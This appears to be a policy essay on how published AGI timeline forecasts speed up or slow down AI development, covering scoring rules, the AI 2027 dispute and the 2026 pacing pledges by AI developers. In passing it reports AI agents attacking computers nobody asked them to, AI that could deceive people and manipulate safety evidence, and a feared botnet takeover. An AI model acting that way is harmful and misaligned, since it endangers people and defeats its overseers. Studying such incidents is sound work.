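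Developers must also be able to trust the AI that helps them. Anthropic warns that once AI automates research, it may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and also be able to deceive people and manipulate evidence. The company therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that stage. If people have to check the AI's safety work closely, they lose some of the time it saved. Lifland calls the companies' plans for accelerating safety research with AI "nebulous", and even taking them into account, he still thinks many years are necessary.

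Even trustworthy AI researchers would help only if developers assigned them to safety work. A developer that feared losing a race would have as much reason to divert these systems and their chips to improving its next model as it has to divert human staff. In August 2026, OpenAI prioritized safety by moving its safety and alignment work to its new secure systems ahead of other research, but it did so just after a serious incident, when caution was easiest to justify.

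## How published forecasts affect the date they predict

Developers base their expectations of AGI partly on other people's published forecasts. A forecast of AGI in ten years may therefore change how hard developers work, and so when AGI arrives. Social scientists faced the same problem in the 1950s when predicting prices and elections, and asked whether anyone could publish a correct prediction about people who would read it.

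### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Two papers from 1954 showed that it is often possible to publish a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered producers who read a price forecast and change how much they supply, which changes the price. Herbert Simon, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*, considered voters who see a forecast and switch to the favourite or the underdog. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a figure that is still right after everyone has read it. Such a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and doesn't jump suddenly as the published figure changes.

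Suppose developers expect AGI in 12 years, and at the level of effort that goes with this expectation it would arrive in 10. Suppose also that the loop gain, *k*, is 0.3 and that developers believe whatever the forecaster publishes. If the published figure is *F*, AGI arrives in

10 + 0.3 × (*F* − 12)

years. A forecaster who correctly works out the figure of 10 and publishes it makes developers expect AGI two years sooner, which brings it forward by 0.6 years. AGI then arrives in 9.4 years, about seven months before the published date. Publishing 9.4 instead would bring it in 9.2. To find the figure that comes true, the forecaster sets the arrival equal to the forecast:

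*F* = 10 + 0.3 × (*F* − 12)

0.7 × *F* = 6.4

*F* ≈ 9.1

More generally, if developers now expect AGI in *E* years and their present effort would produce it in *A* years, the self-consistent forecast is (*A* − *kE*) / (1 − *k*).

The most accurate forecast also leaves the least time for safety work. It brings AGI about ten months sooner than if the forecaster had published nothing, and three months sooner than a published forecast of 10 would.

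If alarm leads to restraint, *k* is negative and the forecast has to be corrected to a later date. At *k* = −0.3, publishing a forecast of 10 years delays AGI to 10.6 years, and the self-consistent forecast is about 10.5. The self-consistent forecast is harder to find when the reaction is strong. At *k* = −1.5, publishing 10 delays AGI to 13 years, but publishing 13 reduces alarm so much that AGI arrives in 8.5, and each further correction misses by more. A forecast of 11.2 years would come true, but the forecaster has to know *k* to find it.

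Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose a government will halt the training of frontier models if a trusted forecaster puts the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or more. The chance is 60% without a halt and 10% with one. A forecast below 50% would be too low because it wouldn't trigger the halt, while a higher one would trigger it and so be too high. A reader who commented on Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* thought such cases were unusual, and compared them to a friend running a half-marathon with the aim of making your prediction of their time wrong. Governments sometimes act on thresholds, but a forecaster seldom knows exactly what they are, so from the forecaster's point of view the chance of a halt probably rises gradually with the published figure.

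The result depends more on the assumption that developers fully believe the forecast. If they move only a tenth of the way from their own expectation to the published one, publishing a forecast of 10 brings AGI forward by about three weeks instead of seven months. Heads of AI companies have their own forecasts and can see their own unreleased models, so an outside forecaster may well influence them no more than that.

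### Why good scores don't guarantee honest forecasts

A forecaster who knows the self-consistent figure may still have a reason to publish a different one. Forecasting contests usually grade probabilities with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better.

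These rules work only if the forecast can't influence the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that for every strictly proper rule there are cases in which exactly one forecast is self-consistent and a different one scores better. They also showed that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it is an extreme one.

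Forecasters whose forecasts influence events can improve their scores by making those events easier to predict. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2030 is 28% if the forecaster announces 0%, and rises by 0.3 percentage points for each point announced. The self-consistent forecast is 40%, because announcing it makes the true chance 40%. Its expected Brier score is 0.240, where lower is better. Announcing 32.5% lowers the true chance to about 38% and improves the expected score slightly, to 0.238. More influence can distort the forecast much further. If each announced point adds half a point to the true chance, and 40% is still self-consistent, the forecaster scores best by announcing 0%, even though the true chance is then 20%.

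The incentive reverses for a forecaster who thinks AGI by 2030 is more likely than not. They can score better by reporting a higher probability than they believe, which would make developers hurry more.

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence on the outcome has a known limit. But these rules reward accuracy very unevenly. The researchers describe paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half, and they proved that every rule that can keep the error this small has the same defect. No proper scoring rule can do so for questions with three or more outcomes, which include AI timelines because each year is a possible outcome. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities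 by 0.10 on average, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets of numbers.

Oesterheld and colleagues found ways to get self-consistent forecasts. The forecaster can treat the probabilities as fixed when choosing a figure, publish it, see how people respond and then revise it. Under suitable conditions, the revisions settle on a forecast that comes true. A prediction market also produces nearly self-consistent forecasts if each trader is too small to gain by moving the price.

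But there may be several forecasts that would come true if published. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, a newspaper predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be self-consistent. Under their formula, a newspaper that kept revising its forecast to match the true chance would end up at 10% if it first published 50%, but at 90% if it first published 70%. Both final forecasts would be accurate, but the bank would probably survive only in the first case. AI could be similar at the intermediate levels of risk where Fudenberg and Koh found that both racing and pacing were stable, and a forecaster who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the safer outcome.

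Few AI forecasters are trying to earn a formal score, but some have other stakes in being right. The AI Futures Project's forecasters offer a bet in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that pays them $100 if AI reaches their "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Sums like that are too small to distort their judgment or behavior. Their reputations matter far more, and a forecaster known for predicting early dates could lose standing if everyone slows down AI development.

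### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates AI research during 2027 while racing China. The story has two alternative endings, one in which the company slows down and people keep control of AI, and another in which the race continues and everyone dies. About a million people visited the website within a few weeks, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the story.

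Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately, as *AI 2027* did, was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". Huang thought *AI 2027* made its story look inevitable by stressing its writers' forecasting credentials and doing little to show where people could change the story's course. In Jessica's podcast interview *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, Huang compared the effect to venture capital, where excitement about a company attracts money that helps it win its market. Huang also objected that *AI 2027* drew a definite line on a chart and mentioned the wide margin of error only after readers had fixed on the line.

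The authors had anticipated part of this. They said their goal was predictive accuracy and that the story was not a recommendation. In a footnote, they wrote that they were "emphatically" not trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and hoped the events would not happen.

That reply defends their motives, but a forecast can fulfil itself whatever its author hopes. Kokotajlo gave a better answer to Huang, who later described the exchange to Jessica. He doubted that the story would influence events much. He planned to publish recommendations later and thought they would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public debate to private decisions by a few powerful people. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his own influence and asked why the group hadn't waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

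Kokotajlo and colleagues also argued that writing a whole scenario had made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed, and that concrete predictions let others check later who was right. They invited rival accounts, and on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page they offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, was disappointed that few good scenarios had followed and that more readers than expected had concentrated on the date. But he was pleased that many people now thought AGI could come quickly, because that was roughly what he and his co-authors had wanted to say. They meant to shorten people's timelines, and forecasters who succeed at that can't assume that nobody will act on the change.

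The story probably did little to hurry the leading developers. It noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all already predicted AGI within five years. It was more likely to influence officials, investors and members of the public who had thought less about the subject. Lifland thought it had also brought people into AI safety, which would help offset any harm from faster development.

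Vance's reaction shows how hard it is to predict what a reader will take from a warning. The columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He didn't dismiss a pause, but he doubted it because of the same race that drives the story's plot. He might have given the same answer without reading the story, since officials in Washington had worried about Chinese technology for years.

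The race also affects the dates in the story. According to *AI 2027: Dwarkesh's Podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander*, a summary of an interview with the two authors, they assumed that an arms race would push governments and companies to remove obstacles, and that progress would be slower without one. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that things would move as fast as in the story. A reader who cites the story as evidence that AGI is near, and that the United States must therefore race, is partly arguing in a circle, because the story's dates already assume a race.

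The story's prediction about China offers a weak test of whether the story fulfilled itself. It predicted that by mid-2026, China would combine its AI projects and put much more effort into acquiring computing power. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project judged that this had probably not happened. If the story had provoked China's leaders into racing, this prediction should have been one of the first to come true. However, nobody knows whether they read the story.

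Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a forecast with a similar date in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters by the end of the decade and expected the American government to become deeply involved in building AGI. He also argued that the United States should protect its AI laboratories from spies and stay ahead of China. He had recently founded an investment firm based on his expectation of AGI.

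Both works describe American developers nearing AGI around 2027 with China close behind. *AI 2027* gave readers less advice than Aschenbrenner's essay and a much stronger reason to be afraid. Someone persuaded by Aschenbrenner had reason to buy chips and build power plants, which would help make his forecast come true, though his calls for tighter security might have slowed developers a little. Five months after his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The timing alone doesn't show that the essay influenced the recommendation, which fear of China could also explain.

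### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The biblical prophet Jonah announced that Nineveh would be destroyed. His warning led its people to repent, so the city survived. Unfolding Atlas argues that forecasts of catastrophe often prevent what they predict, because many people can act on them. Officials build flood defences when they expect floods, and stricter climate policy makes the worst forecasts of warming less likely to come true.

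This leaves an honest forecaster with a dilemma. If climate scientists predict only the warming they expect after governments respond, governments may see less reason to respond. If they predict the warming that would occur without a response, and governments then act, the forecast will look like a false alarm. Unfolding Atlas suggests that this is why climate scientists often make more dire predictions in the popular media than in their papers. It also cites "sleepwalk bias", Stefan Schubert's term for underestimating how much society will adapt to a danger it can see coming.

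The argument applies less directly to AGI, because a forecast date can make developers hurry toward a prize, while a warning about AGI's consequences can lead governments to restrain them to prevent a disaster. Suppose that developers' haste contributes 0.3 to *k* and government restraint contributes −0.5, for a total of −0.2. In the earlier example, publishing 10 would then delay AGI from 10 years to 10.4. But companies can change their plans within months, whereas laws can take years. If the government acts too late, only the developers' 0.3 remains, and AGI arrives in 9.4 years. A warning of AGI in two years is therefore more likely to speed it up than a warning of AGI in ten, unless governments can act unusually fast.

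A successful warning can also make the next one less credible. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a backlash against the forecasters, largely because some people don't understand predictions. It added that nobody associated with *AI 2027* was more than 95% sure of transformative AI even within 20 years. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2028, whether because of technical problems or because the warning worked, readers who took the title as a firm date may conclude that the danger was imaginary.

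### How the forecasts have moved

In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland reconstructed their earlier forecasts. The table shows the years by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The oldest figures are rough because some come from forecasts of slightly different milestones. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the AI Futures Project reported in April 2026.

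| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

The title *AI 2027* was slightly out of date when it appeared. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for an "intelligence explosion" had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely single year and because changing the title would have been annoying. A forecaster's most likely year can come well before their median if they think AGI might take decades, because that possibility makes the median later.

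In early 2026, several newspapers confused the two figures, comparing the old most likely year with new medians, and reported a large delay. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". But Lifland told AXRP that Kokotajlo's median had moved about two years later since publication, and that his most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029.

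Such mistakes matter for a self-consistent forecast because people act on what they think the forecaster said. In the earlier example, if a forecaster publishes 10 years but developers think the forecast was 8, AGI arrives in 8.8 years. To be right, the forecaster would also have to account for how headlines will report the forecast.

A revised forecast from the AI Futures Project offers a partial test of whether such forecasts affect spending. In December 2025, the group's new model moved the date for the full automation of coding three to five years later. *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributes most of this change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research. It says that the modelling improvements changed the group's views more than new evidence did, so the revision can help to isolate the effect of belief. If companies had been taking their dates from the AI Futures Project, the later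 date should have made them less eager to spend. But in January 2026 the four largest investors planned to spend more than $640 billion that year, and by July they had raised their plans by at least $80 billion.

This suggests that the group has little direct influence on large technology companies' budgets. There could still be a small effect, because rising customer demand and rapid AI progress at the time could have hidden it. This is also weak evidence about the effect of forecasts by company leaders, who may care more about each other's views than about an outside group's model.

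Companies can also influence forecasters. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in April 2026, it gave a little weight to the fact that researchers at AI companies kept saying automated AI research was near. The group reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt one would arrive by then. This is sensible, since those researchers see evidence that outsiders don't. But if some of them had shortened their own timelines after reading the group's *AI 2027*, the group would be treating its own earlier view as new evidence.

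In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, largely because of METR's findings about Anthropic. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched METR's findings, gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while a simple extension of the productivity gains that staff reported gave mid-2028. The group published quickly because of the urgency, accepting that the modelling might contain errors.

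The same article called for developers to pause or substantially slow down, so the forecasters were trying to prevent what they predicted. In July, they had also published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, with the kind of recommendations Huang had asked for. It proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios reported.

### What the condition leaves out

Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The group had not made this assumption clear until August 2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some forecasters assumed there would be none. The group then decided to forecast development going "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how much governments might slow it down.

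Under this condition, the forecast will not have been wrong if its warning leads the United States to halt frontier training in early 2027 and no superhuman researcher appears that year. Forecasters can therefore warn of an early date without predicting how people will respond, and a slowdown need not damage their reputations.

The condition "as fast as is technically feasible" deals less well with forecasts that speed AI up. Developers already going at full speed couldn't respond to a forecast by going faster, so the condition would solve this too if taken literally, but the forecasters don't model the greatest possible effort. Their model projects how quickly computing power and research staff will grow, and the AI Futures Project lists investment among the things that could limit that growth. Halstead, one of the forecasters, said in August that he expected more spending on AI than he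 had in December. If a forecast persuades investors to spend more than the model projects, AGI could arrive before the predicted date without anyone breaking the condition.

The November wording allows an even wider range of effort, from ordinary competition to a government crash programme, because it rules out only a slowdown. In the earlier example, a forecast of 10 years at present effort remains correct as a conditional statement even if publishing it causes AGI to arrive in 9.4 years. But a safety team that planned for 10 years would have seven months less than it expected.

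"Substantial" also needs a definition. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold. If AI misses the November forecast by a few months, the forecasters could say that precautions like these were a substantial slowdown, and critics could disagree. Both could argue in good faith, because nobody defined the term in advance.

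In the headline of their November article, Lifland and colleagues predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 but left out the assumption that nobody would deliberately slow it down, so many readers will never see that condition.

### What a forecaster can do

Most forecasters could ignore their own influence without becoming much less accurate. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of an automated coder at roughly 20% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the late 2030s or 2040. Adjusting for a forecast's influence might move these dates by a few weeks, which is trivial in a range of more than ten years. But losing those weeks of safety work can matter even if they are too few to noticeably change the forecast. Ignoring the effect is also a worse choice for people with real power over when AGI arrives, such as the head of a frontier developer who forecasts AGI in three years and sets budgets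 to meet that date.

To model how developers will respond, a forecaster needs to know *k*, which nobody has measured. The table shows how much *k* matters when developers expect AGI in 12 years, would build it in 10 without a forecast, and believe whatever the forecaster publishes.

| *k* | Arrival if the forecaster publishes 10 | Self-consistent forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.3 | 10.6 years | 10.5 years |
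| 0.1 | 9.8 years | 9.8 years |
| 0.3 | 9.4 years | 9.1 years |
| 0.5 | 9.0 years | 8.0 years |

A wrong guess of *k* can make the forecast worse. If the true *k* is −0.3 but the forecaster assumes 0.5 and publishes a forecast of 8 years, AGI arrives in 11.2 years, more than three years later than predicted. A forecast of 10 years would have missed by about seven months. Readers also can't tell how much of a corrected forecast reflects the state of the technology and how much reflects the forecaster's view of human nature. The correction is still useful in private for checking whether the effect is likely to be large.

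Withholding a forecast would preserve some time for safety work if developers relied on that forecast. In the example, AGI would stay 10 years away if the forecast weren't published. But developers would still have their own forecasts and talk to one another. Legislators, university researchers and the public depend much more on published work, and they include many of the people who could slow AI down or prepare for it. If outside forecasters stopped publishing, people would also hear about timelines mainly from companies that use early dates to raise money. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for its work, saying that people who study the trends will be less unprepared for what happens.

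Withholding makes more sense for details that would help developers more than anyone else. Anthropic gave this reason for redacting much of METR's evidence in October. A forecaster could publish a date and the general argument for it while leaving out, for example, which research method looks most likely to produce the next jump in capabilities. Some readers would then trust the date less.

Conditional forecasts for several levels of effort are the best choice for most forecasters. Unfolding Atlas recommends conditional forecasts partly because they show decision-makers how much difference their actions could make. It also suggests that experts may disagree about the risks of AI partly because some assume strict regulation and others assume none. To use invented figures, a forecaster might say that AGI would take 14 years if developers deliberately slowed down, 10 under present plans and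 8 in an all-out race. The forecaster should define each case beforehand, for example by the amount of computing power developers use for training.

These forecasts also have drawbacks. The world will follow only one of the three courses, so nobody will be able to check the other two figures directly. Newspapers will probably quote the earliest of the three. A developer that reads "8 in an all-out race" learns how much time it and its rivals could gain by racing.

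The forecaster can then estimate the chance of each course separately. With a 25% chance of a slowdown, a 60% chance that present plans continue and a 15% chance of a race, the average wait is 10.7 years. If the forecast alarms governments enough to raise the chance of a slowdown to 35% and lower the chance of present plans to 50%, the average rises to 11.1 years, while the three technical estimates stay the same. Because the forecaster's influence affects only the chances of the three courses, a reader who knows more about politics can revise those chances without redoing the work on the technology.

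## Voluntary slowing by developers

Belief that AGI is near can also make developers more careful. In 2026 the heads of several frontier developers warned that AI was starting to speed up its own development and said they should slow down. If they do, the loop gain *k* will be lower than if the belief only made them hurry, and it could be negative.

The year is an imperfect test of how shorter timelines affect developers. Timelines shortened in the same months that AI models broke into other organisations' computers, so a company that slowed down may have been reacting to the break-ins rather than to the shorter timelines. Endorsing a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out, so it matters exactly what each company promised.

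### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a July statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. Their starting premise is that the leading companies think they "could be close to automating AI research". Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

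The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories didn't promise to slow down themselves or ask others to do so immediately. They said society might need "the option to buy time", and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

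Even this modest request could affect a race, because whether firms race or pace can depend on what they expect of each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate, so each would know that its rivals saw the need too. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved.

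OpenAI had already paused some training by then, but in response to an accident. Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later told a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it could increasingly help build its successors. He was also worried by the Hugging Face incident, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He was alarmed by how soon a disaster could happen, and feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network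 of hijacked computers.

He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

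In the essay, Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in, and did not commit to any particular speed of development. Amodei called on governments to require other frontier companies to let evaluators in too. The other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

His rivals replied within hours. Brewster (2026) reports in *'Dario is right'* that Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right". By Berkowitz's (2026) count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, all four of the biggest laboratories, including Hassabis's Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

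Altman and Musk agreed on the principle, but neither man's sentence commits a company to a delay, a limit or an inspection. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would go in imposing new limits. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that by 16 September the wider industry was divided over a coordinated slowdown.

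### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

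The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal duties, though it allows that laws may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could keep every promise in the accord and still race. The accord could indirectly help developers slow down, because a developer is more likely to do so if an outsider can confirm that its rivals have too. But an auditor who only checks whether controls work may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access.

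The signatories and officials disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Anthropic's November steps

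Anthropic first promised a specific delay on 30 November, in Amodei's second essay. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the numbers it learns in training, harder to steal. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

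Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

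Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period during which its researchers may not use its most advanced new models to improve future ones, as Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) explained. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. He calls Anthropic's measures "first steps" that the company hopes to formalise over time, so they are weaker than a permanent policy. Anthropic has kept its September promise and begun working with embedded evaluators.

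The November delay is the best evidence so far that expecting AGI soon can lead a developer to slow down. Amodei says that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard. But he had cited the Hugging Face incident when he first called for pacing, and Anthropic might not have raised its standard without that incident.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but also want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each new threshold of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't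 define the first threshold or settle how a developer would prove that it had met the standard. OpenAI's post also says the company had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*.

### How much time the steps gain

The AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's measures. The day after the essay, Lifland reported that a 14-day waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if developers maintained it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. It would delay automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The six-week delay to one pretraining run would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates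 this effect.

A six-week delay gains so little time because the rest of the research continues. Anthropic's staff can keep looking for better algorithms with the help of existing models and run experiments on the chips the training run would have used. When the run starts in January, it can include whatever they have found. The company mainly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model would have made research 6% faster, the company loses about two and a half days of work.

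The waiting period gains more time because it applies to every significantly better model, not just one. Later models also do a larger share of the research, so two weeks without the newest one slows progress more. The delay to white-collar automation is longer because more of these waits come before it.

Even this larger delay is small compared with the speedup the feedback loop could cause. If *k* is 0.1, a two-week delay cancels the speedup caused when developers' timelines shorten by about four and a half months. If *k* is 0.5, it cancels the speedup caused when they shorten by only four weeks.

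Moving staff could slow Anthropic more than delaying the run does. If the company permanently moved 5% of its research labour to safety, algorithmic progress would slow by about 2.5%, or nine days a year, according to Cotra's simple formula. The real effect depends on how much of the work AI is already doing, since Anthropic can replace some of the missing labour with more copies of its models.

A delay can also reduce risk without changing when AGI arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights better, its next model will be harder to steal. Lifland's estimate of two to three days does not include this benefit. He also sees the waiting period as good practice for longer ones.

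### Why one company may not slow the field

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Because they are so close, the delay puts Anthropic at a significant competitive disadvantage but can slow the field only to a limited extent.

Suppose the leading developer would fully automate AI research on 1 March 2028 and its closest rival on 1 April. If the leader fell six weeks behind schedule, or even stopped for a year, the rival would get there first and the field would be delayed by only one month. The delay could be even shorter, because staff and customers who leave the slower company may go to the faster one.

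The field could slow by more than this, because a slower leader gives its rivals less to copy and less reason to hurry. If that set the rival in the example back by two weeks, to mid-April, the field would lose the full six weeks. Nobody has measured how strongly developers react to a rival's slowdown, and they may react differently than they do to a rival's success. A company might relax when the leader pauses, or it might see a chance to overtake.

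The length of the delay therefore depends on rivals' plans, which the slowing company can't control. If all the leading American companies slowed down together, they would avoid this problem among themselves, but their lead over China would limit how long the slowdown could last. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than six to 12 months.

### What would make a pledge credible

A developer that wants to slow down only if its rivals do has to know whether they are really slowing down. Suppose that, compared with carrying on, it gains 10 by slowing down alongside a rival and loses 15 by slowing down alone. Slowing is worthwhile only if the chance that the rival complies is above 60%. At 50% the developer can expect to lose 2.5, and at 80% it can expect to gain 5. Making cheating easier to detect can therefore make a reluctant company willing to slow down, even if its leaders care no more about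 safety than before.

Embedded evaluators could supply that knowledge. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks. An evaluator who can see training schedules and internal messages would notice if a company secretly started a run it had promised to delay, which a visitor who sees only finished models would probably miss. The evaluators must also be free to publish more of their evidence than METR's assessors could in October, because a pledge will do little to reassure rivals who can't check it.

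*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers could respond to dangerous capabilities, describes a scheme in which several developers share one auditor and all agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. A company that finds a danger then doesn't have to pause while its rivals continue. In simpler versions, developers pause in response to public pressure or promise each other to pause under certain conditions. All of these may conflict with antitrust law, because rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason.

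A company can promise more than it would dare to alone if its pledge depends on what rivals do. Anthropic, for example, could commit to a long waiting period that applied only while OpenAI and Google kept one too. But if the condition is badly written, every company has an excuse to wait for another to start, and a single careless company could release all the others from their promises. A safer pledge would combine a short unconditional delay with a longer one that depends on rivals.

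Public reports would let outsiders check the details. For the 14-day period, Anthropic could publish the dates when its staff first had access to each advanced model and when they first used it to improve a later one. It would also need to define how much better a model must be for the rule to apply. Otherwise, a company could split one large improvement into several small ones and never have to wait.

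### The critics

Some critics doubt that Anthropic is giving anything up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", marketing that makes a company look careful. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed to the staff Anthropic had moved away from building models, a step that a mere change of schedule wouldn't require.

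Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, Nolan reported, which suggests investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. However, rumours had spread that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the delay.

A slowdown can also suit the companies that are ahead, because they keep their lead if everyone slows down equally. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without making them sacrifice "commercial advantage". Self-regulation raises a similar worry, because the companies choose the standard and then judge whether they have met it. Pacing may still be a good idea, but these concerns give smaller rivals a reason to want someone other than the leaders to write the rules.

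Others believe Anthropic means well but is doing far too little. Lifland called the November essay "a step in the right direction, but not far enough" and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of leading by example, the race to the top. Mowshowitz argues that a company racing to superintelligence makes others race too, while the safety standard it sets for them is still "woefully inadequate". On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

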